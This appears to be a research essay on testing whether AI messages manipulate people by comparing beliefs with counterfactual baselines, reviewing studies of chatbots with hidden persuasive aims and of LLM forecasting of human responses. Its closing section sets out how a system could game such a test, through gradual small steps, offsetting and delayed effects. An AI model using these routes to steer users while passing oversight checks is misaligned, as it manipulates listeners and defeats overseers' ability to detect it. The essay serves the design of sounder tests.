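People also seem to consider comprehension when they judge whether a lie is acceptable. According to Chicago Booth's *Eight ways lying seen as moral*, many participants in a series of experiments found it acceptable to lie to someone whom the truth would confuse. This gives some support to a best-message baseline that allows simplification. It doesn't excuse the company, which could have sent one clear page.

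However, the standards would wrongly flag a conscientious official who sent the same 900 pages because the householder had asked for everything on file.

### Framing and taste

Both of the surgeon's framings get the same verdict under every baseline in the table, because the patient ends up with the same belief about her chances. Her choice may still depend on the framing. Suppose patients like her choose the operation 80% of the time after hearing the survival figure, 62% of the time after hearing the fatality figure, and 65% of the time after reading a leaflet with both.

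With the leaflet as the baseline, the survival figure changes the choice by 0.15 and fails, while the fatality figure changes it by 0.03 and passes. If the baseline is instead the hospital's ordinary practice, and that practice is to quote survival, the survival figure passes, while the fatality figure changes the choice by 0.18 and fails. Both surgeons give the patient the same information. No effect-based test can show why a surgeon chose one figure over the other.

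The best-message baseline doesn't help, since the two messages are equally accurate and lead to different choices. Full information and ideal deliberation can help if the patient would settle on one choice after seeing that the figures are equivalent. If her choice would still depend on which figure she had read last, these baselines provide no single choice to use as the standard.

A message can also change behaviour without changing what people would say they believe. In Harris's example, some visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon sincerely believe it is safe but can't bring themselves to step onto it. Similarly, a politician who keeps repeating accurate statistics about crimes by immigrants might strengthen people's association between immigrants and crime while their stated beliefs stay correct, so the politician would pass every test of belief.

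Harris considers several ways to say when an association is faulty. One is to compare it with the associations an ideal reasoner would have in an ideal informational environment. This is close to an ideal-deliberation baseline for associations, but Harris doesn't settle on it, and it would be harder to measure than beliefs.

In the case of the man who came to like talk shows, both references flag the feed, and two of the standards have nothing to measure. The third standard gives a range rather than a single answer, because whether he would endorse his new taste on reflection depends on the conditions of the reflection. Ordinary judgment about the case is also unsettled. The references would flag many changes of taste that nobody minds, but the change in his viewing is large, and a company may have profited from it.

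A small experiment shows how this applies to moral judgments, which may also have no agreed answer to use as a baseline. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's initial rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

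| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (the same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The scale spans 8 points, so a tolerance of 0.10 is 0.8 points. Measured from the initial ratings, the average push towards strictness is 1.25 points, which fails the test, and the average push towards leniency is 0.50 points, which passes. Yet the chatbot was doing the same thing in both cases, and there is no standard for judging which direction was an improvement.

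Regression to the mean could also have inflated the shifts, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. People whose first ratings are unusually high or low tend to give more moderate ones later, even if nothing happens in between, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The average for the neutral conversations could have hidden this effect because it combined high and low initial ratings, which would move in opposite directions.

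Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is only weak evidence, because people can like a salesman while knowing that he is trying to influence them.

### A story and an argument that end in the same place

The charity's anecdote fails against both references and passes all three standards. The failures don't mean much, because a good argument from mortality statistics would fail too. The passes are more worrying, because the charity would also have passed if it had brought the donor to 0.90 by making her feel guilty about her holiday, or by flashing pictures too briefly for her to notice.

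Any test that looks only at the final belief has this limit. Let m be the anecdote and m′ the argument. If q(m) = q(m′) and both messages have the same baseline b, then

|q(m) − b| = |q(m′) − b|

so the test must treat the two alike. Changing the tolerance won't separate them, nor will replacing b with a better baseline or using ten baselines at once.

*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* reports that a philosophical argument increased charitable giving, as emotional appeals had in earlier research. The argument was based on Peter Singer's comparison of refusing to donate to refusing to rescue a child from a shallow pond. A charity could therefore raise the same sum with either kind of appeal, and a test based on donations alone would not distinguish them.

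People distinguish between ways of producing the same result. In the ratings that Muir and colleagues collected, presenting logical reasons averaged 1.92, presenting evidence 2.24, telling a story 2.88, making an emotional plea 3.63 and eliciting guilt 4.49. So people would probably accept the anecdote, which they see as closer to persuasion than to manipulation. They would be much less likely to accept eliciting guilt, although the table would look the same.

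In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) tested this more directly by keeping the outcome fixed. In one scenario, rated by 403 Americans, a man sways the respondent to vote against the mayor, and respondents read either that he offered reasons or that he offered none. In the other, rated by 428 people, a phone app changes the respondent's eating habits with either text messages that give reasons or subliminal images of healthy food. In both, people found the influence clearly less manipulative when it came with reasons.

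The respondents knew there were reasons for voting against the mayor but never saw them. The experiment therefore shows that people give credit for offering reasons, but not how much they care whether the reasons are good.

An effect-based test could separate the story from the argument by also measuring how each donor's belief responds to new evidence. Suppose both donors are at 0.90 and then learn that the nets are arriving torn. The donor who heard the argument falls to 0.30, because she knows why the nets were supposed to work. The donor who heard the story stays at 0.75, because the news doesn't affect the girl in the story, who is still alive. Full information about the torn nets supports 0.25, so the story now fails and the argument passes.

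This follow-up takes more work, because a researcher has to think of the right new fact and then question people again. Researchers still couldn't distinguish two messages that lead to the same belief now and the same responses to every later fact, even if the messages worked in very different ways.

### Requiring several baselines

Since each baseline makes different mistakes, it is tempting to combine them. Four ways of doing this give the following verdicts on the first six cases:

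| Flag the message if | Fire | Selected truths | Anecdote | Silence | Data | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any baseline flags it | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| all five flag it | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| at least three flag it | passes | flagged | passes | flagged | flagged | passes |
| no message and full information both flag it | passes | flagged | passes | passes | passes | passes |

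If a message had to pass all five baselines, nothing in the table would pass, including the fire warning. Flagging only messages that fail all five would be too lenient, because a speaker could defend a message by citing any one baseline it passes. The van seller would cite the sales sheet, and the company would point out that the householder's estimate hardly changed.

The majority rule gives the same verdicts as the standards in these cases, because the standards account for three of the five votes and always agree. Adding two more references, such as another leaflet and a typical competitor's message, could reverse the result without anyone learning anything new about the message being judged.

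The last rule is the most promising, because it requires both that the message made a real difference and that the listener ended up far from the truth. It clears the fire warning and the walker, and it counts the van seller as manipulative. Its drawback is a new incentive to say less, since a speaker who starts to correct a mistake can pass only by correcting nearly all of it or very little. The seller fails at 0.35 but would pass by leaving the buyer at 0.30 or lower, so he does better by dropping the remark about the exhaust. The pharmacist who lowers a man's confidence in a useless supplement from 90% to 70% also fails, but would pass by lowering it only to 80%.

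Counting only movement away from the truth removes that incentive. But if the baseline is silence, none of the six cases counts as manipulation. The seller has brought the buyer closer to the truth, the walker has changed nothing, and the company has made the householder's estimate worse by only 0.05. If the baseline is the neutral message, the walker and the company count as manipulative, but the seller still doesn't, because the sales sheet would have been even less informative.

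None of these combinations separates the anecdote from the argument or from a guilt trip. They all use the same final belief.

### Adding a condition on the method

If people object to the method, a test could examine it directly. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* includes a separate count of manipulative techniques, which covers eight kinds of cue.

Some evidence suggests that such cues match what people object to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested messages that used tactics such as playing on the fear of missing out or pressing the user to respond. People rated every tactic as more manipulative than a control message.

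The cue score could be combined with a baseline in two ways, which lead to opposite errors. Suppose the baseline is full information, and a message fails only if it both leaves the listener far from the truth and contains a cue. The van seller, who speaks calmly and truthfully, would then pass, and so would the company with its 900 pages. The guilt trip would also pass, because it left the donor at exactly 0.90.

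If either fault is instead enough, the guilt trip counts as manipulative, as it should, but so does the fire warning if appeals to fear are on the list, even though the colleague was right to frighten people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about wanting to do something seriously immoral. Using a list of cues therefore requires a judgment about which emotions suit the situation, which is another baseline.

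A broader condition is that the influence must not bypass the listener's reasoning. *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (Dekker, 2024) gives this condition modest support. Dekker surveyed Dutch citizens about an invented campaign that used social norms to change when people used energy. Among the 100 people in the final analysis, ratings of how manipulative the campaign was correlated with ratings of how far it bypassed reason (a correlation of 0.42), but not with ratings of how harmful it seemed.

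That last result conflicts with the correlation of 0.42 that Muir and colleagues found between manipulation and harm. But Dekker's respondents judged a single mild campaign, while the techniques in the other study included some as severe as threats. Dekker also used a convenience sample and measured the bypassing of reason with only two questions, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

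A condition about reasoning still has to account for people who simply trust what they hear. One way to apply it is to ask whether the same method would have worked equally well for a false claim, which is similar to the test that Carlsmith credits to Shulman. A moving story might well raise money for a useless charity, whereas a sound argument from the charity's mortality statistics could not. But a shout of "fire" empties a building whether or not there is a fire, and patients who take a doctor's word would usually have taken it if the doctor had been wrong. Applied strictly, the condition would flag most of what people learn from one another.

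The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator doesn't choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. This definition handles most of the seven cases well. The colleague shouted because shouting tells people about the fire, so the shout isn't manipulative. The seller and the company presumably did not choose their methods to help anyone understand, so they count as manipulative even though they said nothing false. The conscientious official would not count as manipulative.

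But this loses much of the appeal of effect-based tests, because carelessness is a fact about the speaker rather than the listener. The condition may also cover too much. A friend who lightens the mood with a joke before asking for help moving house didn't choose the joke to reveal reasons. In the ratings by Muir and colleagues, humour averaged 2.81 and friendliness 2.96, well towards the persuasion end, although people thought these techniques hid the speaker's intentions better than any of the others. Dekker also found no support for the idea in people's ratings, since those who thought the campaign's makers were more indifferent to giving reasons did not find the campaign more manipulative.

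A test could ask people which messages they find manipulative instead of defining bad methods, but their answers depend partly on who is speaking. In the study by Niker and colleagues, respondents called the same influence less manipulative coming from a close friend who shared their worldview than from an acquaintance whose views they didn't know. In the study's scenario about eating, they even found subliminal images from a trusted source less objectionable than reasoned messages from an unfamiliar one. Such a test would give campaigners the most freedom with their own supporters.

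People may also fail to notice that they are being manipulated. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 79% to 87% of participants found two manipulative AI agents helpful with financial decisions, compared with 98% for a neutral agent. Without prompting, 13% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive in one manipulative agent, and 29% did in the other. On emotional problems, fewer than 10% did.

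Asking onlookers instead would help with a single conversation, but it would help less if the onlookers use the same AI system. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility that a system could change its users' views about what counts as manipulation. If enough people came to see guilt trips as ordinary friendliness, a test based on their ratings would also fail to classify guilt trips as manipulation.

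## Which baselines a superhuman predictor could compute

The comparison of the seven cases assumed that we know what each listener would have believed under every baseline. Researchers can ask a listener what she believes after the message, but they have to estimate what she would have believed under the baseline. A superhuman predictor seems well suited to making that estimate, though it would have to predict very different things for different baselines.

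| Baseline | What the system must predict | What data could train it | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | The listener's belief on the same date without the speaker | Control groups, and surveys that question the same people repeatedly | Withholding the message from randomly chosen listeners |
| Neutral message | Her belief after one particular other message | Responses to that message and similar ones | Sending that message to randomly chosen listeners |
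| Best message | Her belief after every message the speaker could have sent, and which beliefs are true | Responses to a great many messages, and a source of facts | A trial of a message that leaves people with more accurate beliefs |
| Full information | For a factual claim, only the fact; for a choice, what she would choose if she knew everything relevant | Evidence about the claim; choices by people who learned some of the facts | For a claim, better evidence; for a choice, nothing direct |
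| Ideal deliberation | Her belief after deliberating under conditions that someone has chosen | Deliberative polls and similar events | Holding the deliberation, if people can actually hold it |

The neutral-message baseline is probably the easiest of the five to predict when the quantity is a choice or an opinion, because researchers can send people the neutral message. The no-message baseline is also easy for a ten-minute chat, since without the chat the listener would usually have believed something close to what she said beforehand. It is much harder for a year of watching a video feed, because the system would have to forecast a year of news and conversations that never took place. Researchers could keep some people off the feed for a year as a check, but those people would still hear from friends who use it.

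### Searching for the best message

For the best-message baseline, the system also has to search through possible messages. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, so no system will score them all. A trial can show that a particular message beats the system's supposed best, but no trial can rule out the existence of a better one.

Searching for the best message also exaggerates what it could achieve. Suppose 1,000 candidate messages would each leave a listener 70% confident of the truth, and the system's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest forecast will be about 86%, because the search selects the one with the largest upward error. An honest speaker who leaves the listener at 70% would then appear to fall 16 points short of the best message. Testing the winning message on a new group of people would correct this, since their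 confidence would average about 70%.

The system also needs a way to judge what is true. Even an accurate forecast that a message will leave a tenant 95% sure that her boiler is sound doesn't show whether the message would make her belief more accurate. Data on what people believe may be misleading when most people are wrong.

### Listeners nobody has met

Full information is the only baseline that doesn't require predicting the listener when the claim is factual, because the claim can be checked directly. An engineer can check a claim about a boiler, for example, by inspecting it. If the listener is making a choice instead, the system has to predict what a fully informed person would want, even though no one has ever observed such a person.

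The nearest substitute is to inform people gradually and extrapolate, but later information can reverse the trend. Suppose voters' average support for a tax is 0.40 at first, 0.50 after an hour of study, 0.55 after two hours and 0.575 after three. Each change is half the previous one, which suggests a limit of 0.60. If the fourth hour covers a loophole that makes the tax nearly worthless, though, support might fall to 0.30.

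Existing predictors of human behaviour can fail badly in this kind of extrapolation. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested methods that use language models to predict behaviour from descriptions of experimental tasks. Under new experimental conditions, the predictions were sometimes wildly inaccurate, and some reversed the true relationship. Standard validation did not reveal the problem.

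Someone has to specify what ideal deliberation is before a predictor can forecast its outcome. A perfect predictor could forecast what the voter shamed about her salary would think after each of the four kinds of deliberation discussed earlier, but its forecasts would not determine which kind counts as ideal. Better forecasting helps if every reasonable set of conditions leads to nearly the same opinion, because then nobody has to choose between them.

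### Average effects and individual effects

Even when researchers can test a baseline directly, trials measure only average effects, because nobody both receives a message and goes without it. Forecasts of the effect on each person can therefore match the trial's result exactly on average and still be wrong for every individual.

Suppose a chatbot discusses a tax with 1,000 voters, and the quantity is the probability they give to the claim that the tax will raise wages. Without the conversation, half of them would be at 0.40 and half at 0.60. The conversation moves everyone in the lower half up to 0.60 and everyone in the upper half down to 0.40. The average effect is

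(500 × 0.20 − 500 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0

If the system forecasts an effect of zero, it is exactly right about the average but wrong by 0.20 about every voter. With a tolerance of 0.10, the chatbot should fail for all 1,000 voters, but an overseer who uses the average effect will pass it.

A randomised trial would confirm the forecast. Both groups would average 0.50, with half their members at 0.40 and half at 0.60, so neither the averages nor the spread of answers would reveal that the chatbot had moved anyone. Asking the voters before the conversation would reveal the movement, provided their opinions would otherwise have stayed the same. Splitting the results by age would also reveal it if the chatbot had moved younger voters up and older ones down, but researchers have to think of the right characteristic to split by.

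A trial does at least set limits on how many people a message misled. Suppose 60% of people believe a falsehood after a message, and 50% believe it in the control group. The message must have misled at least 10% of the audience. It might have misled as many as 50%, if it also corrected 40% who would otherwise have been wrong. The trial alone can't narrow this range.

Researchers can always observe a simulated subject both with and without a treatment, as *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) argues. For the real person, they have only a forecast of each outcome, and at least one of those outcomes is never observed.

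*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work by Perkowski on when such forecasts give valid effects. In his model, the simulated response is the true response plus several errors, so with Z = 1 for the message and Z = 0 for the baseline it can be written

Ŷᵢ(Z) = Yᵢ(Z) + ηᵢ + β_Z + noise

Here ηᵢ is an error specific to person i, which is the same with and without the message, and β_Z is an error specific to the condition. Subtracting one simulated response from the other removes ηᵢ but leaves β₁ − β₀.

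Suppose a system overestimates a woman's confidence by 0.15 whatever she hears. It forecasts 0.80 after the chatbot and 0.65 after silence, when the true figures are 0.65 and 0.50. If an overseer compares her measured confidence after the chatbot with the forecast for silence, both are 0.65, so the chatbot seems to have had no effect. Comparing the two forecasts gives the correct effect, 0.15. But this works only if the error is the same in both conditions, and nobody can check that for her, because she talked to the chatbot and her confidence after silence was never observed.

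### How well models forecast averages

Language models already forecast the average results of many experiments about as well as groups of people do. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), a study in *Nature*, used 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond in each condition, then compared the conditions to forecast each effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects.

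In a second archive, of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

Forecasts can correlate highly with true effects and still be the wrong size, and in the *Nature* study they were systematically too large. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 5, 10 and 15 points correlate with them perfectly, but a test with a tolerance of 10 points would wrongly flag the third message. A high correlation is therefore enough to rank messages by influence, but not to test them against a tolerance.

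Models are also worse at predicting how an effect varies. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* also reports that another team's system predicted the results of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. That team's paper, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), notes that accuracy was close to zero on 18% of the conclusions, which an overseer would want to identify in advance.

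### How well models forecast individuals

Simulations of particular people have improved, but mostly at reproducing opinions those people already hold. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since updated with the model Claude Opus 5.5) simulated 1,052 Americans who had each given a two-hour interview and filled in long surveys. The researchers gave the model each person's responses and asked it to answer other questions from the General Social Survey as that person would.

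| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a useful limit because we can't expect a forecaster to match people much better than they match themselves. The simulations come fairly close to that limit. But on five economic games with real money, none of the prompted simulations was more accurate than guessing the average choice for everyone. When the researchers simulated five published experiments, the simulated effect sizes correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were typically about five times too large. That correlation comes from only five experiments, so it could easily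 change.

Older simulations captured much less about the individual. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared real people with "digital twins" built from their answers to 500 questions, using 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than simulations built from demographic facts alone, while random answers were 63% accurate. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2. Park and colleagues did better, at least on survey questions. Their simulations agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a generic simulated person 64% of the time.

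More training data should help. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They found that fine-tuning on individual responses improved predictions even for studies that were not in the training data.

### Forecasting belief change in conversation

The study closest to a test of manipulation is Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which introduced a benchmark called PUPPET. Each of the 1,035 participants, recruited in the US and the UK, picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for at least five exchanges, and rated the belief again. In some groups, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, either a harmful one, such as selling something,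 or a helpful one.

They then gave four language models the transcript, the belief and the first rating, and had each predict the second rating:

| Model | Correlation with the actual change | Average size of error, in points | Average error, counting direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

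DeepSeek's forecasts were almost exactly right on average but off by about 16 points for the typical individual, as in the example of the 1,000 voters. The participants' ratings changed by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other. So judged by individual error, only GPT-4o clearly beat a forecast of no change for everyone. But the correlations show that the models could partly predict who would change and in which direction.

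Adding each participant's demographic details and personality scores made little difference, except for a modest improvement with DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues also tried nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation or rating persuasive language. Eight did not correlate significantly with the size of the belief change, and the ninth had a correlation of only 0.14.

These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But the task was easier in one respect than predicting a baseline, because the models could read the actual conversation. For the best-message baseline, a system would have to predict both what the listener would say in a conversation that never happened and how she would respond to it.

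GPT-4o's root-mean-square error was about 20 points. Errors that large would make the test useless for individuals. If a system's baseline forecasts had normally distributed errors of that size and the tolerance were 10 points, the test would flag about 62% of messages that had no effect.

Average effects are much easier to establish. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of belief rating in a randomised trial with 488 people. All talked to a model with a harmful hidden aim, and some saw an interface that pointed out its manipulative tactics. Those who saw the interface moved 78% less toward the model's aim on average. This is good evidence that the interface works overall, but it can't show whether the interface protected nearly everyone somewhat, or most people completely and a few not at all.

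### Asking people what they would have thought

One check on a baseline needs no model. After the message, researchers can ask the listener what she would have believed without it.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, tested this against the more common question of whether some information changed people's minds. They thought people often answer the common question by stating their opinion. In a 2017 poll, 29% of registered voters in Alabama said allegations of sexual misconduct had made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, but many of them probably meant they supported him anyway.

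In the alternative, which Graham and Coppock call the counterfactual format, people state their opinion and then guess what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. To check the guesses, the researchers picked information that few participants could already have known and showed it to a random half. Everyone gave an opinion and then guessed what they would have said if they had been in the other half.

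Ten pieces of information and two political parties gave 20 comparisons with the experimental result. The common question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of them, more than the 10 expected from guessing. The counterfactual format gave the wrong direction in three, all cases where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but its estimate of the effect's size was significantly off in six of the 20.

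The experiment found that an allegation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, lowered Republicans' support for him by 2.01 points on a 7-point scale and hardly affected Democrats' support. When asked the common question, most Republicans reported no change, while 87% of Democrats said they had become less likely to support him. The counterfactual format gave estimated drops of 1.07 points for Republicans and 0.49 for Democrats. It correctly identified Republicans as the more affected group but underestimated how much their support fell. If the tolerance were 1.5 points, the experiment would put the allegation's effect on Republicans above it, but their own guesses would put it below.

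Graham and Coppock describe the guesses as people's beliefs about an effect, not as measurements of it. Nobody could check an individual guess, since the experiment gives only averages. They also cite research showing that people remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If the same is true of guesses, a listener whose opinions a chatbot has changed a lot will tend to understate the change. After a year of conversations, she may be unable to imagine what she would think without them. The method is probably most useful as a quick warning, because it is worth finding out why someone reports that she would have thought something very different.

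### Auditing the system's own estimates

Overseers can check a system's no-message and neutral-message baselines even if it predicts people much better than they do, because scoring a forecast takes much less skill than making one. Someone who can't forecast the weather can still count how often it rains on days when the forecast gave a 20% chance of rain.

In an audit, the system could record two forecasts before each conversation, one of what the listener will believe after its message and one of what she will believe under the baseline. A random draw would then decide whether she gets the message or the baseline, and overseers would question her afterwards to check the matching forecast. The system must record both forecasts before the draw, because otherwise it could take more care over the one that will be checked.

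Overseers can then correct the system's average. Suppose it forecasts baseline beliefs b̂ for N listeners, and n of them, chosen at random, actually get the baseline. The corrected average is

b̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ b̂ᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (bⱼ − b̂ⱼ)

where the first sum covers all N listeners and the second covers only the n whose baseline belief bⱼ the overseers observed. If the system forecasts an average of 0.62 for both groups and the n listeners actually average 0.50, the correction is −0.12 and the corrected figure is 0.50. It is right on average however bad the forecasts are, and even if the system biased them deliberately.

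A weaker overseer can still benefit from a stronger predictor without trusting it, because good forecasts reduce the number of people needed. With the best weighting, forecasts that correlate with the truth at 0.46 would make a control group of about 790 as informative as one of 1,000 without forecasts. At a correlation of 0.95, about 100 people would be enough. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) develop related methods for using model predictions in trials. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions.

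An audit could even support conclusions about individuals if the predictor were good enough. Suppose the forecast baseline is within 0.02 of what people report for 99% of the listeners who got the baseline. Because the draw was random, the forecasts should be about as good for the listeners who got the message. An overseer could then subtract the forecast from a listener's measured posterior and be fairly confident of the message's effect on her, even though nobody observed that effect. Current models are far from this accuracy, and on some questions it may be out of reach for any predictor because people don't answer consistently.

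If the overseers want to rely on forecasts of effects, the audit has to include listeners who got the message as well as those who didn't, because accurate predictions of individual answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three lightweight language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors were only 7% larger than those of ordinary regressions for individual answers, but about twice as large for the effects of the messages. Li and Ji also used the control group to choose instructions that made the models match individuals' answers more closely. Showing the model answers from similar people gave the best match, but it made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

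Held-out trials can also miss errors that affect few people. Suppose a system gives false baselines only for journalists who write about its developer, and they make up one listener in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 listeners has about a 37% chance of including none of them, and if it includes one, her result will look like noise. Overseers could sample journalists separately, but only if they suspected that journalists were the target. A trial this year doesn't show that the forecasts will be accurate next year, when people are more used to the system.

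For the best-message baseline, overseers could reward a rival system for finding better messages, then test its suggestions on people. Each message that did better would prove a shortfall at least as large as the improvement. Repeated failures would be weaker evidence that there is no shortfall, because the rival might overlook the same messages.

When no trial can produce the baseline, overseers have much less evidence for checking a system's estimate of it. Suppose a chatbot leaves a voter's support for a tax at 0.70 and estimates that the voter's support would be 0.72 with full information. The chatbot passes the manipulation test, but it would have failed if its estimate had been 0.45, and no observation could contradict either estimate. Overseers can test its forecasts of how people respond to a few more facts or a weekend of discussion, and reject a system that gets those wrong. But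 a system that gets them right might still misjudge or misreport what the fully informed voter would think. If several independently built systems gave different estimates, overseers would know that at least one was wrong, but the systems might agree only because they had learned from the same data.

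## How a system could pass the test and still steer the listener

A system could pass the test and still steer people, even if overseers have audited its estimates of the baseline and found them accurate. This is because a developer can train the system on the same baseline, as researchers did with the penalised recommender and with the model they rewarded for low belief misalignment. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. A test that works well on ordinary chatbots may therefore work badly on one that has been trained against it for months.

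Researchers who study side effects met most of these problems between 2018 and 2021, in small simulated worlds. They faced much the same choice of baseline, although their agents moved objects such as vases rather than influencing people's opinions.

### Small steps

Suppose a chatbot is discussing a tax with a voter who thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the tax will raise wages. The test uses her belief at the previous turn as the baseline and flags only changes larger than 0.05. If each turn raises her belief by 0.05, she reaches 0.80 after ten turns, and the test flags none of them.

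With the baseline fixed at 0.30, the test flags the second turn, which takes her to 0.40. But it would also flag a tutor who took her to 0.80 by explaining good evidence, or a chatbot that talked about football while she changed her mind by reading a newspaper.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines for side effects. The *starting state* is the fixed baseline, which led an agent to take a customer's sushi off the belt. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. This baseline excludes changes that would have happened anyway, so the newspaper's effect no longer counts against the chatbot. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

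They preferred the stepwise version because the inaction baseline caused a problem called *offsetting*. In one simulation, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for departing from the baseline while the vase is intact. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. A tutor trained with the same baseline and rewarded for exam results would have a reason to make its pupils forget what they had learned after the exam.

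The stepwise baseline counts each change once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. But it is very close to the baseline that let the chatbot move the voter to 0.80. This caused fewer problems in the side-effects work because Krakovna and colleagues used a penalty instead of a cut-off. If the penalty is proportional to the distance, ten steps of 0.05 add up to the same penalty as one step of 0.50, whereas all ten would pass a cut-off of 0.05. But if the distance is squared, the ten small steps add up to a penalty of only 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, compared with 0.50² = 0.25 for the one large step, so a system would again do better by going slowly.

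A test that resets its baseline should therefore add up the distances and compare the total with a tolerance. The total also includes random variation in people's answers, so a long conversation that has no effect could eventually fail the test.

Delayed effects are another difficulty. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Similarly, a chatbot might persuade a patient to stop listening to her doctor. Her belief about her treatment stays the same today and changes next month, when she ignores the doctor's advice. Krakovna and colleagues address this by predicting two futures, one with the latest action and one without it, assuming in both that the agent does nothing afterwards. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, points out that the predictions must extend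 far enough ahead to include the delayed effects.

Some offsetting is good, however. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and must close it to keep the wind from knocking over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and predicted futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. Similarly, if a chatbot accidentally misled someone, correcting the mistake would count as a second change.

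Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new baseline that permits good offsetting and prevents bad offsetting. *Low impact agency* adds that undoing an old change can cause serious harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on that change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it penalises each action's effects only once and gives inaction a penalty of zero.

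A newer proposal limits both the speed of influence and its total. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a person's expected preferences under the AI system with those under a reference policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. With Δ_t for the distance between the two at time t, they require

Δ_t ≤ δ_max for every t, and Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change and B to limit the total. But Δ_t is the whole gap from the reference at time t, not the change since the previous step. If we apply the rule to the voter, with a reference that stays at 0.30 and δ_max at 0.05, the chatbot fails on turn two, just as it did with the fixed baseline. The total charged against B also grows for as long as a gap lasts. A gap of 0.02 that persists for 50 steps uses up a budget of 1, even if the system never mentions the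 subject again. It would probably be better to set separate limits on how much the gap may grow in one step and how large it may become. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the choice of reference open.

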